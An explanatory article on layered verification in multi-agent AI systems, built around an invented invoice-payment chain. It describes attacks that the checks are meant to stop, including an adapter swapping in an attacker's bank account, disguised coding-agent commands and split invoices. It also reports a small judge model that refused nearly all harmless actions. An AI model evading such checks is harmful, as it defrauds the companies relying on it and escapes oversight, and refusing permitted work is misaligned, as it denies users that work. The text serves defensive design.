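# Per-ring verification: AI agent systems in which each layer checks the output of the layer below

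## What per-ring verification is and where the idea comes from

Per-ring verification is a way of arranging several AI agents in layers so that no agent's work counts as correct until the next layer has checked it. Diagrams often show these layers as concentric rings. The aim is to stop errors before later layers build on them.

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that can take actions as well as answer questions. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) describes it as a model in a control loop that receives a goal and calls tools until it determines that it has finished. The tools are other programs, such as a database search or a bank's payment interface. Unlike a chatbot, an agent may move money on the basis of a wrong answer without waiting for a person to act on it.

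Developers split large jobs among several agents to gain role specialisation and structured communication, according to *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Each agent does one kind of task and passes on its result in an agreed form. Later agents therefore depend on what earlier agents produced, and if that contains an error, a later agent may reject it, revise it or adopt it. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) counts an error as having spread only when a later agent adopts it, either by repeating the false statement or by relying on it. Mentioning the statement while explicitly rejecting it does not count.

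Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, followed errors through a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher copied figures from company filings, an analyst computed changes and ratios, a writer turned these into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency. Each later agent saw only its predecessor's output. In the paper's illustration, the researcher gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst computes an 8.3% rise from the wrong figure, and the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruptions, an explanation that can't be looked up in a filing. The reviewer has no filings to compare with and approves the paragraph.

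Singh and Pawar planted 346 such errors just after the first stage and asked GPT-4o to find suspicious claims without giving it the true figures. It flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output and 50.9% of those in the reviewer's. With a single check after the last agent, 58.4% of the errors remained in the finished reports, compared with 16.2% when there was a check at every handoff.

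That gap overstates the effect of placement alone. The final check could detect an error, but by then nothing could correct it, so its result had to be close to the 60.7% that survived with no check. The checking programs also had the true figures, which few real systems can rely on having, and the agents ran on models that are now old. The direction of the result is easier to believe than its size, since a copied figure is easier to compare with its source than a sentence based on that figure. The result also doesn't make a final check unnecessary, because under the end-to-end argument, an old principle of network design, only a check at the far end can verify the whole.

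### The pattern

Under per-ring verification, an output moves to the next layer only after it passes a check, whereas in Singh and Pawar's unguarded chain it went through unless a later agent happened to object. Each layer makes the check itself and does not rely on a lower layer's assurance. If an output is rejected, it goes no further, and the system must redo the work, pass it to a person or stop.

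Afoud and Wu give a stricter version with four conditions. The verdict must come from a component other than the one that produced the work. An ordinary program, the controller, must enforce the verdict rather than pass it to the producing agent as optional advice. Each checker must inspect only one level of the work, so that a rejection shows which level introduced the fault. The system must allow only a finite number of retries, then decline to answer and name the level that failed.

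The first two conditions matter most. In the usual agent design, one model chooses the action and then decides whether the result is good enough, and nothing outside the loop can overrule it. Afoud and Wu cite earlier work in which models that checked themselves without outside feedback became less accurate. Their own definition is still fairly lenient, because it counts a fresh call to the same model, with restricted input, as a separate component. This allows correlated misses, in which the checker overlooks the same errors that the producer made.

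"Per-ring verification" is a description rather than an established name. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (2026) calls the practice "Propose-Verify-Act-Verify", a Microsoft developer blog (2026) calls it "verification layers", and Singh and Pawar call it "boundary gates".

### An invented example: paying supplier invoices

Imagine a company that pays its suppliers through a chain of four agents. The company is invented, but the work is ordinary.

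| Layer | What it receives | What it checks | What it then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | An invoice, as a file attached to an email | The file opens, is an invoice, and bears the company's name | Extracts the supplier, invoice number, lines, total, due date and bank account |
| Worker | The record of extracted fields | No field is missing, the lines add up to the total, and a purchase order covers the goods and the price | Drafts a payment |
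| Coordinator | The draft payment | The amount equals the invoice total, the bank account matches the supplier register, and the company has not already paid this invoice | Puts the draft into the day's batch |
| Executor | The batch | The batch total equals the sum of its payments, no payment exceeds the company's limit, and every account still matches the supplier register | Sends the money through the bank |

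Each row is a layer, or ring, which takes the output of the layer below, checks it, does its own work and passes the result up. "Below" means earlier in the chain that produces the work, so the reader is the lowest layer and the executor the highest. The order doesn't depend on which layer holds more permissions. The reader has no agent beneath it and receives its input from the outside world, which is a reason to be more careful there. Only the bank is above the executor, and once the money has left, a further check can find a mistake but may not be able to undo it.

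An artefact is what passes from one layer to the next, such as the record, the draft or the batch. A contract is the written statement of what an artefact must satisfy before the next layer accepts it, and the table's third column summarises the four contracts. A check is any test that accepts or rejects an artefact, and the checker is whatever performs it. In *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening*, the checkers are agents separate from those that carry out the business, and they are bound to the contracts they verify. In the invoice system, each layer starts by running the check itself.

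Checks come in two main kinds, which Afoud and Wu call gates and judges. A gate is a check in ordinary program logic, such as adding up the invoice lines, that gives the same result on the same input every time. A judge puts a question about the artefact to a language model. The worker can use a judge for questions that are much harder to program, such as whether "advisory work, March" on an invoice means the same as "consulting, first quarter" on a purchase order. Afoud and Wu point out that a repeatable gate is not necessarily correct, because it passes any artefact that is wrong in a way its rule does not cover.

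A check can fail in two ways. A false acceptance, or miss, lets a wrong artefact through, as when the worker passes a record with a misread total. A false rejection refuses a correct artefact, which can leave a supplier waiting for money that the company owes. A blind spot is a class of errors that every check of a given kind accepts, however often the system repeats the check. For example, a check that adds up an invoice's lines will accept an invoice with a correct total even if the goods never arrived.

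A common source is a record, document, model, library, key or instruction that two or more layers depend on. The supplier register is one, because the coordinator and the executor both consult it. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from and what has handled it since. For a bank account number, it might show that the number came from the second page of an emailed invoice, that the reader extracted it, and that nobody has yet confirmed it with the supplier.

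### Two meanings of "ring"

In computing, the word "ring" referred to a level of permissions long before anyone built agents. The term comes from Multics, a time-sharing operating system that a group at MIT developed with Honeywell and, until 1969, Bell Telephone Laboratories. In March 1972, Schroeder and Saltzer's *A Hardware Architecture for Implementing Protection Rings* described how a processor could enforce the scheme. Every running process has a set of rings numbered from 0, and each ring's access rights are a subset of those of any lower-numbered ring, so ring 0 has the most rights. Multics had eight rings.

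When a program tries to read, write or execute a segment of memory, the processor compares the program's current ring number with limits stored for that segment, and allows or blocks the attempt. A program can move to a more privileged ring only by entering at designated points. Schroeder and Saltzer call these points gates, but they control entry and do not test the quality of any work. The processor does not check the value that the program writes, so a ring 0 procedure with an arithmetic error can store the wrong number anywhere it is allowed to write.

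Later processors kept the idea, with ring 0 for the core of the operating system and ring 3 for ordinary programs. In April 2026 Microsoft applied it to agents in its Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that intercepts an agent's actions before they take effect. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* describes the toolkit's execution rings as "inspired by CPU privilege levels". A week later, on a Microsoft blog, mosiddi (2026) listed four rings in *Agent Governance Toolkit*. An agent's ring depends on its trust score out of 1,000. An agent with a score under 400 is in Ring 3, where it may only read, in a sandbox. A score of 400 gives access to Ring 2 and its standard tools, 700 to Ring 1, and 900 to Ring 0, where an agent can modify the policies.

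A later draft specification, Microsoft's *Agent Hypervisor Execution Control* (May 2026), sets different thresholds and reserves Ring 0 for operations that a human engineer attests to. The software determines which ring an action requires (Ring 3 if the action only reads, Ring 2 if it is reversible, Ring 1 if it is not) and refuses the action if the agent's own ring is less privileged. In the invoice company, the reader could do its extraction in Ring 3, but the executor would need Ring 1 because the company cannot count on reversing a bank transfer.

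A system can have permission rings without checking content. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* states that the toolkit blocks an agent from calling a forbidden tool but does not detect whether the content sent to an allowed tool is a hallucination, meaning something the model made up. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* likewise says that the toolkit "governs agent actions, not model outputs". An executor with permission to send money can therefore pass every ring comparison and still send the wrong sum to the wrong account. Microsoft leaves such errors to the application's own validation.

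A system can also check outputs at each layer without ranking privileges. The levels in Afoud and Wu's design rank specifications, from the overall request down to a single step. Singh and Pawar's checks compare numbers with reference figures and don't grant or withhold rights. A payment system needs both permissions and content checks, because permissions stop the reader from sending money and content checks stop the executor from sending the wrong amount. Other uses of "ring" add to the confusion. In *The Three-Ring Architecture* (2026), Ring 3 is the whole layer of language models and agents in a company's software, a "satellite" governed by Ring 2.

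### From checking access to checking content

Both meanings draw on the habit of checking at every boundary, which comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles. The closest to per-ring verification is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since authority may have changed in the meantime. A layer that skips its own check because the layer below has already made one relies on an earlier result in a similar way.

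Another of their principles, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse by default and have the designer list the conditions for permission. Their reason for it applies well to agents. A mistake in such a mechanism tends to refuse something legitimate, such as a payment owed to a supplier, and people notice quickly because the supplier calls. If the mechanism instead lists what to keep out, a mistake tends to let something in. That can go unnoticed for a long time, since a supplier who is overpaid might not report it.

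But in complete mediation, "authority" means the right of access. *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first section of the 1975 paper, expressly excludes from its definition of protection any feature that only prevents mistakes. Per-ring verification applies the security rule largely to the mistakes that Saltzer and Schroeder excluded.

Zero trust is the more recent source of the idea, and the one that writers on agents usually invoke. Companies used to defend the edge of their network and give broad access to anyone inside it, so an intruder who got past the edge could move about freely. The Jericho Forum publicised this weakness in 2004, and John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust" for the alternative. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and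 Technology, start from the premise that "trust is never granted implicitly". They define zero trust in terms of access decisions that are made for each request, grant the least privilege needed, and presume that the network is compromised. They compare implicit trust to an airport boarding area, where everyone who has passed one checkpoint counts as trusted. Zero trust shrinks that area by moving the checkpoint as close as possible to each thing worth protecting. The checkpoint has to establish that the requester is authentic and that the request should be allowed.

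Zero trust, when applied to agents, addresses a problem very close to the one per-ring verification addresses. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes how each hop between agents adds a hidden assumption that a downstream call is trustworthy because the upstream one was. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP03 Establish trust boundaries between agents* lists implicit trust among internal agents as a common error. The remedies, however, focus on the sender. Red Hat proposes issuing a new short-lived, narrowly scoped access token for each hop, and AWS proposes separating agents into network zones and verifying every caller's identity. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) also focuses on the actor, but goes further by distinguishing who is acting from whether that actor should perform a particular operation now.

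Some designs do check the message itself, to a limited extent. The protocol in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) authenticates the data that agents exchange and checks its form against a schema, a template that specifies the required fields and the type of value each may hold. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a secure channel protects a message in transit but does not guarantee that an agent's request still matches the task it was authorized to perform. It proposes a cryptographic proof that the message obeys constraints fixed in advance, but even this proof does not show that the model's output is correct in meaning.

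Suppose the reader in the invoice company misreads a total of €4,150 as €4,510. Its credentials are valid, it is allowed to send records to the worker, the record arrives unaltered, and the total field contains a number, as the schema requires. All these checks pass, as they should. The worker can catch the error only by comparing the total with something else, such as the invoice's line items or the purchase order.

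## Dividing the system into layers and stating what each must check

The invoice company has one boundary for each of its four agents. This is only a starting point, since a designer could give one agent two boundaries or let two agents share one. Two published principles help with the choice. Afoud and Wu draw boundaries along the levels of a job's specification. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) draws them at the moments when new information arrives.

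### Where to put the boundaries

VReAct, Afoud and Wu's design, uses the V-model of software engineering, which pairs each stage of design with a test of the same scope. Its specification has three levels: the requirements (the request and a statement of what would satisfy it), the plan (the subtasks, their order and the data that passes between them) and the single step (one tool, one input and one expected type of result). A unit check compares one result with the specification of its step, an integration check compares the assembled results with the plan, and an acceptance check compares the final answer with the request. Because each check is paired with a level, a failed check also shows where to resume. If a unit check fails, the system repeats that step. If the integration check fails, the system plans again and discards only the work that depended on the faulty part.

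One of their test runs shows what the integration check is for. The agent had to name the son of the Italian navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The correct answer was Sebastian Cabot. The agent correctly found Esparza's birthplace, Guadalajara in Mexico, but then looked for a navigator connected with that region and found the wrong man. In the next step, it looked for the explorer of the east coast of the region found in the previous step, although that step had returned a person, and it answered James Cook. Every result passed its unit check because each was present, had the right type and came from a retrieved paragraph. A simple program that compared types between steps would have stopped the chain, but Afoud and Wu had not yet built one. The invoice company would have the same kind of fault if the worker paired a correct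 record with another supplier's genuine purchase order.

Bensalem and colleagues instead divide the layers by when each check can be made. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if they need it. Before the robot moves, the first layer can compare the robot's plan with the caregiver's permissions and the residents' rest hours. A second layer blocks the visit to Room 15 after the robot's sensors detect that staff are carrying out a clinical procedure there, which wasn't available information at the first check. A third layer works while the robot is moving, and halts it when a resident steps into the corridor.

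They argue that this job needs at least three stages. A single check before the start, covering both the plan and the state of the building, would have to guess the building's state or assume the worst and block almost everything. If it waited for the sensors, the robot might already have begun a plan that nobody authorised. If the checks on the building and on movement were merged, the permission to operate would change with every movement, so the motion controller would have nothing fixed to rely on. A component that checks both the plan and the movement must do so at two different times, so it still contains a boundary between the two checks.

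That last step makes the claim hard to refute, since any single component that succeeds counts as several layers with hidden boundaries. The practical point still holds, because nobody can audit a hidden boundary separately. The number three applies less widely, because it comes from machines that move, and a bank transfer has no trajectory to control. The invoice company can still use the rule that a check can't come before the information it needs.

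The principles can pull apart. Bensalem and colleagues object to dividing a system by its artefacts, because the verdicts on one artefact may depend on facts from different times. A draft payment's bank account can match the supplier register in the morning and not in the afternoon. But timing alone doesn't show who should redo the work after a rejection, which is the strength of VReAct's pairing. Used together, they give a workable procedure:

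1. List every statement that must be true before the money leaves.
2. Next to each, write the earliest point at which the company has the information to decide it. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) applies the same rule to software that calls language models.
3. Put a boundary where new information comes in. The worker can test the arithmetic from the record alone, but the price needs a purchase order, a duplicate payment needs the payment history, and the batch total needs a finished batch.
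4. For each statement, name the layer that must redo the work if it is false. If one check's failures lead to different layers, split the check.
5. Mark the statements that can become false later, and test those again just before payment.

Applying the procedure to the invoice company shows that no layer checks whether the goods arrived. A purchase order records only what the company ordered.

### Who may read what

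A useful check needs more than a boundary between layers. VReAct sets four conditions: the verdict comes from outside, it is binding, each checker covers one level, and retries are limited. Under these conditions, a run can end only in an answer that named checkers accepted or a refusal that includes the evidence the checker used.

The verdict must come from outside the producer, and using a separate checker does not guarantee this. A checker that starts from the producer's account of its work is likely to follow the same reasoning to the same mistake. Afoud and Wu therefore specify what each role may read.

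| Role | Reads | Never reads |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The requirements and the list of available tools | Any result of execution |
| Designer of the steps | The plan, and the contract for its own component | How other components do their work |
| Executor of one subtask | Its objective, contract and checks, and its own earlier rejections | The requirements, the plan, other components' work, earlier transcripts |
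| Gate | The artefact and one condition | Everything else |
| Judge | The artefact and the level of specification paired with it | Every other level, and all transcripts |
| Controller | Everything | |

At the invoice company, a judge that compares "advisory work, March" with a purchase order would receive the two descriptions but not the reader's notes on why the invoice looked fine.

Afoud and Wu have tested only part of this. Their pilot had unit and acceptance checks but no integration check, and the agents kept an ordinary running transcript instead of the restricted inputs in the table. The 47 runs used Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model, on five questions that each needed four linked look-ups. Without checks, no run produced an answer. Ten runs reached a limit of 12 steps, and when the researchers removed the limit, ten more called the same tool repeatedly until the model's provider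 cut them off. With checks and no planner, eight runs out of ten answered correctly and two declined to answer. Adding a planner reduced correct answers to one in ten. In nine cases a rejection led to a different answer that then passed, and gates produced eight of those corrections.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. The second pass over the questions gave exactly the same results as the first, so "eight of ten" amounts to four questions out of five. The versions with checks also had loop controls, such as a rule against repeating an identical action, and Afoud and Wu concede that this rule alone may have prevented the endless loops. The judges were the same model as the worker. The planner may have done poorly because it lacked an integration check, as Afoud and Wu suggest, or just because 12 steps were divided among four subtasks. The most important limitation is that no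 run gave a confident wrong answer, which is the error that per-ring verification mainly exists to stop. The pilot is decent evidence that simple checks make a weak agent stop for a stated reason, but it doesn't test whether they catch plausible mistakes by strong agents.

### Contracts and the problem of trust

Bensalem and colleagues connect their layers with assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract states an assumption about what the layer receives and a guarantee about what it delivers if the assumption holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and the guarantee is that the agent refunds no more than the authorised limit.

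In a chain, each layer assumes what the layer below it guarantees. The reader guarantees that its record matches the invoice file. The worker assumes this and guarantees a draft for the right amount, which the coordinator then assumes. A designer can therefore examine one layer at a time. Bensalem and colleagues also use the chain to calculate bounds on the reliability of the whole system.

A layer that assumes the guarantee of the layer below is trusting that layer, which per-ring verification seems to forbid. Worse, in the classical form of these contracts, a false assumption voids the guarantee, so a worker that drafts a flawless payment from a bad record has not broken its contract. Bensalem and colleagues propose softer contracts, in which a small violation weakens the guarantee in proportion. This requires a way to measure how much two plans differ in meaning, and they acknowledge that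 nobody has one for language models.

It is better to treat the assumption as a list of things to establish at the boundary. For each item, the receiving layer can either run the test itself or accept evidence that someone else has run it, in which case the quality of the evidence matters most.

A valid signature shows which component produced a message, but not whether that component changed what was approved. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a payment that a gateway approves to a merchant under an alias. A later component, the adapter, looks up the bank account behind the alias, substitutes an attacker's account and signs the result. The signature is valid because the adapter did produce the message. If the system issues its payment permit only after this step, the permit covers exactly the attacker's account. In addition to the assumption and the guarantee, Zheng and Yang's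 contracts therefore state which fields must cross unchanged and which changes a component may make if it has independent evidence for them. Here the evidence would be a signed entry from a trusted directory that links the alias to the account.

Zheng and Yang tested a program built this way on 2,560 simulated attacks covering 32 kinds of fault. None caused harm, while the best of the incomplete designs let 65.6% through. Zheng and Yang run a security company and designed both the faults and the defence. They describe the result as a test of conformance to their rules, not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

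A proof is stronger than a signature because the recipient can verify it without trusting whoever made it. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching to an action a cryptographic proof that the action satisfies stated constraints. The idea comes from programs distributed with a proof of their own safety. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026), an agent can run an approved calculation and submit a proof that it did so, and the system accepts only the proven output. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states that a proof can show that a system fits its model but can't show that the model is accurate. For example, a correct calculation on a misread total gives a wrong payment, and a payment that the record shows as within budget may still carry extra fees.

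A layer should test again when the test takes little effort, when the fact may have changed, or when the layer below supplied both the artefact and the evidence for it. For example, the worker should always add up an invoice, because doing so takes almost no time. A certificate is enough when the fact is settled, repeating the test would take a lot of effort, the certificate identifies the exact artefact, and its reliability doesn't rest on the producer's word. If the worker has the purchasing department's signed approval of an order, dated 3 March, it doesn't need to ask the department again whether it approved the order that day.

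### What must cross a boundary

A receiving layer needs the artefact, the contract, evidence and provenance. The contract must not come from the layer being checked. If the reader misreads a total as €4,510 and also writes "expected total: €4,510" in the record, comparing the two won't reveal the error. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to both sides of the comparison. The application or the task's owner specifies the permitted outcome, and a separate interface observes what happened. If the agent supplied either, the check would become "self-attestation".

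*Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* also keeps the contract outside the checker. Each checker applies one contract, which it receives as input at run time. An ordinary program compares the contract's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its content, with the registered one, and any mismatch goes to a person. Someone who gains control of the checker therefore can't quietly loosen the rules by changing the checker's memory. But every new version of a contract requires rebuilding and redeploying its checker.

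None of this ensures that the contract itself is correct. The same architecture derives contracts from how a business already works, including its exceptions and failures, and requires conditions that a program can observe when the work takes place. For example, a contract can require that the supplier is active in the register, but not that the supplier is reliable.

Deriving a contract from two separate sources can reveal omissions. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* does this for 496 places where software calls a language model. One agent works out the expected contract from a description of the task without seeing the code, while another extracts the conditions that the code enforces without seeing the expected contract. A third agent compares the results. Because the first two agents work from separate inputs, agreement can't result from one copying the other.

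Evidence is whatever the checker needs to repeat the test. For the invoice record, this means the original file and the position of each figure in it, since a summary by the reader would contain any mistakes the reader made. Each field has its own provenance record. Zheng and Yang record the source of each value together with a hash of the value, so that an account number from an email isn't mistaken for one from the supplier register after two or three handoffs.

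### The gap between check and use

A verdict describes the artefact and the world at the time of the check. If either changes before the system acts, the system is relying on an outdated verdict. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. They have known about it for decades from operating systems, where an attacker could swap a file after a program had checked it.

Agents widen the gap between looking and acting, because a model may spend seconds reasoning in between. An advertisement can load over a button while the agent is deciding to press it, or a price can rise after the agent has compared it with the budget. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 agent tasks in banking, travel and office work and judged 56 of them exposed. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, found the flaw widespread across ten open-source browser agents.

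Zhang and colleagues describe a case similar to the invoice company's, in which an application approves the payment of invoice 4711 and someone then blocks the supplier. The approval is no longer valid, even though the request hasn't changed. *Approved Too Late* (2026) replayed decisions in five simulated environments and found that, after the same delay, between 5.3% and 48.4% of verdicts had changed. A single expiry time for all checks would therefore be too strict in some places and too loose in others. The paper recommends giving each approval a rule for deciding whether it is still valid when used, and a fallback for when it has expired. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the system must keep the facts behind the approval so that it can compare them with the current case.

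One remedy is to shorten the gap between the check and the action. Lilienthal and Hong fused pairs of tool calls into single operations, which cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in one test environment. But with all their defences combined, the share of runs containing the flaw fell only from 12% to 8%. Shortening the gap is worthwhile, but it doesn't establish which payment the verdict applied to.

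The system can use a hash to tie the verdict to the exact artefact that was checked. The coordinator hashes the draft it approves and stores the hash with the verdict. Immediately before sending a payment, the executor hashes it and refuses to send it if the hashes differ. Changing even one digit of the account number changes the hash.

The same payment can be written with the amount as "4150" or "4150.00", or with its fields in a different order, and each version will have a different hash. Wang (2026), in *CAVA*, therefore hashes a standard form of the action instead of the raw text. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) uses RFC 8785, a published standard that fixes the order of fields, the format of numbers and the spacing.

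The hash must also cover everything that determines the effect. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) found that in 296 of 542 software commits (saved sets of changes), the approved file stayed the same while files it depended on changed. Similarly, if a draft identifies the supplier only by number, its hash stays the same when someone edits the supplier's bank account in the register, so the draft should contain the bank account number.

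A hash doesn't stop the executor from sending the same approved payment twice. In *HGC* (2026), each approved action carries a right to send it at most once. The system rechecks the authority and the approval just before sending, and uses up the right before the request goes out. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, combines such tests at one enforcement point, which checks the signatures, policy version, exact match between permission and action, expiry, single use, and whether the agent is in quarantine. Goujon's design is conceptual and includes no measurements. It assumes that nothing alters the action after the test, so in the invoice company the test belongs after the last program that rewrites the payment message.

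A request that exactly matches what was approved can still have unapproved effects. In another version of the invoice 4711 case, the database marks the invoice as paid but also creates a notification that nobody approved. Zhang and colleagues' system holds the database changes open, compares them with the approved outcome, and undoes them if they differ. On twelve business tasks, it rejected all 39 combinations of task and planted fault and accepted every run without a fault. A bank transfer can't be held open this way. If the bank's reply is lost, the executor should treat the outcome as unknown and find out what happened before trying again, because it may otherwise pay the supplier twice.

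### A contract for the invoice worker

The worker's contract governs the record that arrives from the reader. Written out in full, it might look like this:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Artefact | One record for one invoice: supplier, invoice number, lines, total, due date and bank account |
| Source of the contract | The finance department writes it and registers its hash. Neither the reader nor the worker can edit it. |
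| Evidence | The original file, the hash that the mail system stored on arrival, and the page and position of every field |
| Provenance | For each field: the email and file it came from, the program that extracted it, and whether anyone has confirmed it |
| Gates | 1. Every field is present and has the right type.<br>2. The file's hash equals the stored one.<br>3. Every amount in the record appears at the stated position in the file.<br>4. The lines add up to the total, to the cent.<br>5. An open purchase order for the same supplier covers every quantity, at no more than the agreed price. The checker fetches the order from the purchasing system itself. |
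| Judge | If the wording differs: do this invoice line and this order line describe the same thing? The judge reads only those two lines. |
| Accepted on certificate | The purchasing department's signed approval of the order |
| Rejection | The verdict names the failed condition. Failures of 1, 3 or 4 go back to the reader, at most twice, and then to a person. All other failures go to a person at once. |
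| Guarantee | The draft pays the invoice total, leaves the supplier and bank account as they are in the record, and includes the hashes of the record and the order. |
| Validity | The verdict lapses if the record or the purchase order changes. |
| Not established | That the goods arrived, that the bank account belongs to the supplier, or that the invoice is still unpaid |

If the reader misreads €4,150 as €4,510, the record fails the third and fourth conditions and goes back to the reader with the reason. If the purchase order is missing, the record goes straight to a person, because rereading won't supply it.

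A forged invoice is harder to catch because, if someone changed the bank account before the email arrived, the record will still match the file and pass every gate. The contract therefore lists what it does not establish. The coordinator's checks cover the bank account and earlier payments. None of the four layers checks delivery, so the company has to add a check, perhaps by requiring a warehouse receipt before the coordinator accepts the draft.

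## Choosing the kind of check for each layer

The worker's contract already combines several kinds of check: gates test the record, a judge compares two descriptions, and a person handles the cases that remain unresolved. A designer can also run the work to see what it does, or formally prove properties of the program that handles it. In rough order of increasing cost, the options are gates, running the work, judges, formal proof and human review. The choice shouldn't depend on cost alone, because each can settle questions that the others can't.

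### Gates

A gate can check anything that a program can decide from the artefact and a fixed rule, such as whether a field has the right format, a number lies within a range, or an agent has permission to act. Gates come first because they take almost no compute, and they made most of the corrections in the pilot by Afoud and Wu. At the invoice company, a gate catches a missing due date, a total that doesn't match the lines, and a payment over the limit. International bank account numbers contain two check digits, so a gate can also catch almost any misread digit, but it will accept a swindler's account number if the number is valid.

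How much a gate catches depends on what it examines. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) compared two sorts of gate with a judge on 252 actions that a coding agent might propose. Of these, 132 were attacks, such as a program disguised as a text file, and 120 were harmless programming work.

| Check | Attacks blocked | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
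| Pattern matching on the text of the action | 43.9% | 0% |
| Small local language model as judge | 100% | 98.3% |
| Deterministic rules, before adjustment to the test | 93.9% | 0% |
| Deterministic rules, after adjustment to the test | 100% | 0% |

Pattern matching looks for suspicious strings, while the deterministic rules examine what the action would touch. They find a file's real location, look up the machine behind a web address, and measure how large an archive becomes as it unpacks. An attacker can reword a command more easily than change its effect. Likewise, the invoice company gains more from looking up the account that will receive the money than from searching the payment message for suspicious words.

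Both scores come from researchers testing their own system, but the 100% for the adjusted rules is weaker evidence than the 93.9%. The original rules missed eight attacks. Three could do no harm in the system, and the other five exposed real gaps. The researchers then wrote five rules to close those gaps and ran the same cases again. The 100% therefore shows that the new rules stop the attacks that prompted them, but not how many unfamiliar attacks would get through.

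The judge's score is a poor guide to judges in general. The model was small, with only 4 billion parameters, and was prompted only to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. It caught every attack by refusing nearly everything. Hegelich and colleagues concede that a frontier model, one of the most capable available, would refuse harmless work far less often.

Gates can miss harm that builds up over several actions. In a second test, with 12 attacks of five steps each, an idealised policy that checked each step separately missed four attacks, because each of their steps was within the task's permissions. Rules that also inspected files and tracked where data came from stopped all 12 attacks and allowed 12 harmless sequences. A supplier could exploit the same weakness by splitting an €18,000 invoice into two of €9,000 when the limit is €10,000. To catch this, a gate has to add up recent payments to the same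 supplier.

Gates also do badly on work they were not written for. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) ran 174 text-pattern rules on 560 actions that a checker should block. The rules missed 13.4% overall, but 52.9% in a set drawn from areas they did not target, such as cloud administration and databases. No attacker was adapting to the rules in this test.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) separates exact checks, in which a failure proves that the action is wrong, from comparisons with an imperfect reference, and traces every false rejection to the comparisons. Adding up invoice lines is an exact check. Comparing a bank account with the supplier register can lead to a false rejection, because the supplier may have changed banks and the register may not show it yet.

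A language model can help write the gates. *NOMOS* (2026) has a model translate a written policy into rules once. For an airline's policy, this took 40 model calls and produced ten rules, which then run without a model. The translation needs testing, though. In a *VerifierBench* (2026) task about changing the location in a user's profile, the checking program that GPT-5.6-sol wrote rejected all six correct results because it could not parse the profile. The one that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote accepted all six, but also 12 of 18 wrong ones, because it checked the new location without properly checking that the name and email had stayed the same. A payment gate could similarly confirm a corrected amount but miss a changed bank account. The company should therefore test every generated gate on invoices it already knows to be good or bad.

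### Running the work

Some facts are not in the artefact. To find them, a checker can run the code an agent wrote, repeat its calculation, or query the system of record, the database the company treats as authoritative on a subject.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6*, argues that a check catches more errors when it turns the work into another form. An agent that rereads its own code may repeat the reasoning that led to the mistake, while a test result or a screenshot shows what the code does. Meiklejohn offers this as a design principle without measuring it, but two cases in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) fit it well. In one, a user asked an agent to deploy a project with a certain tool, and the judge in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allowed the command, but the tool also overwrote a source file. In the other, a database update that the user had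 requested also deleted three tables. The damage was not apparent from the wording of either command, but the approver blocked both when a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, ran them first and reported their effects.

Exploring the app before writing a check also helps. *VeriCUA* (2026) compares three ways of deciding whether an agent has completed a task in a phone app. A judge that looked at images accepted 15.4% of the failures, a generated checking program accepted 16.9%, and a checker that first explored the app accepted 7.7%. That last checker also gave no verdict in 18% of cases, so part of its advantage comes from leaving cases undecided.

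Some questions can't be answered by reading alone, however capable the reader is. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) contains 142 tasks for agents in companies, each in two versions, one where the action is authorised and one where it isn't. In 140 of them, the starting text is identical in both versions, byte for byte. A checker that sees only this text and always gives the same answer to the same input can therefore be right about both versions in at most two of the 142 tasks. It has to query the company's systems to do better.

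An invoice for goods that never arrived looks exactly like an invoice for goods that did. A query to the warehouse's receipts can tell them apart, and a query to the payment history can find a duplicate. Neither query can show that the record itself is right. If a warehouse worker booked in ten boxes and only eight came, the query returns ten. The company can build the payment file in a test environment, but it can't rehearse the transfer itself, because that moves real money.

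### Judges

A judge suits statements that depend on meaning, such as a claim that a hotel bill belongs under an order for staff training, because no practical list of rules covers all the ways suppliers describe their work.

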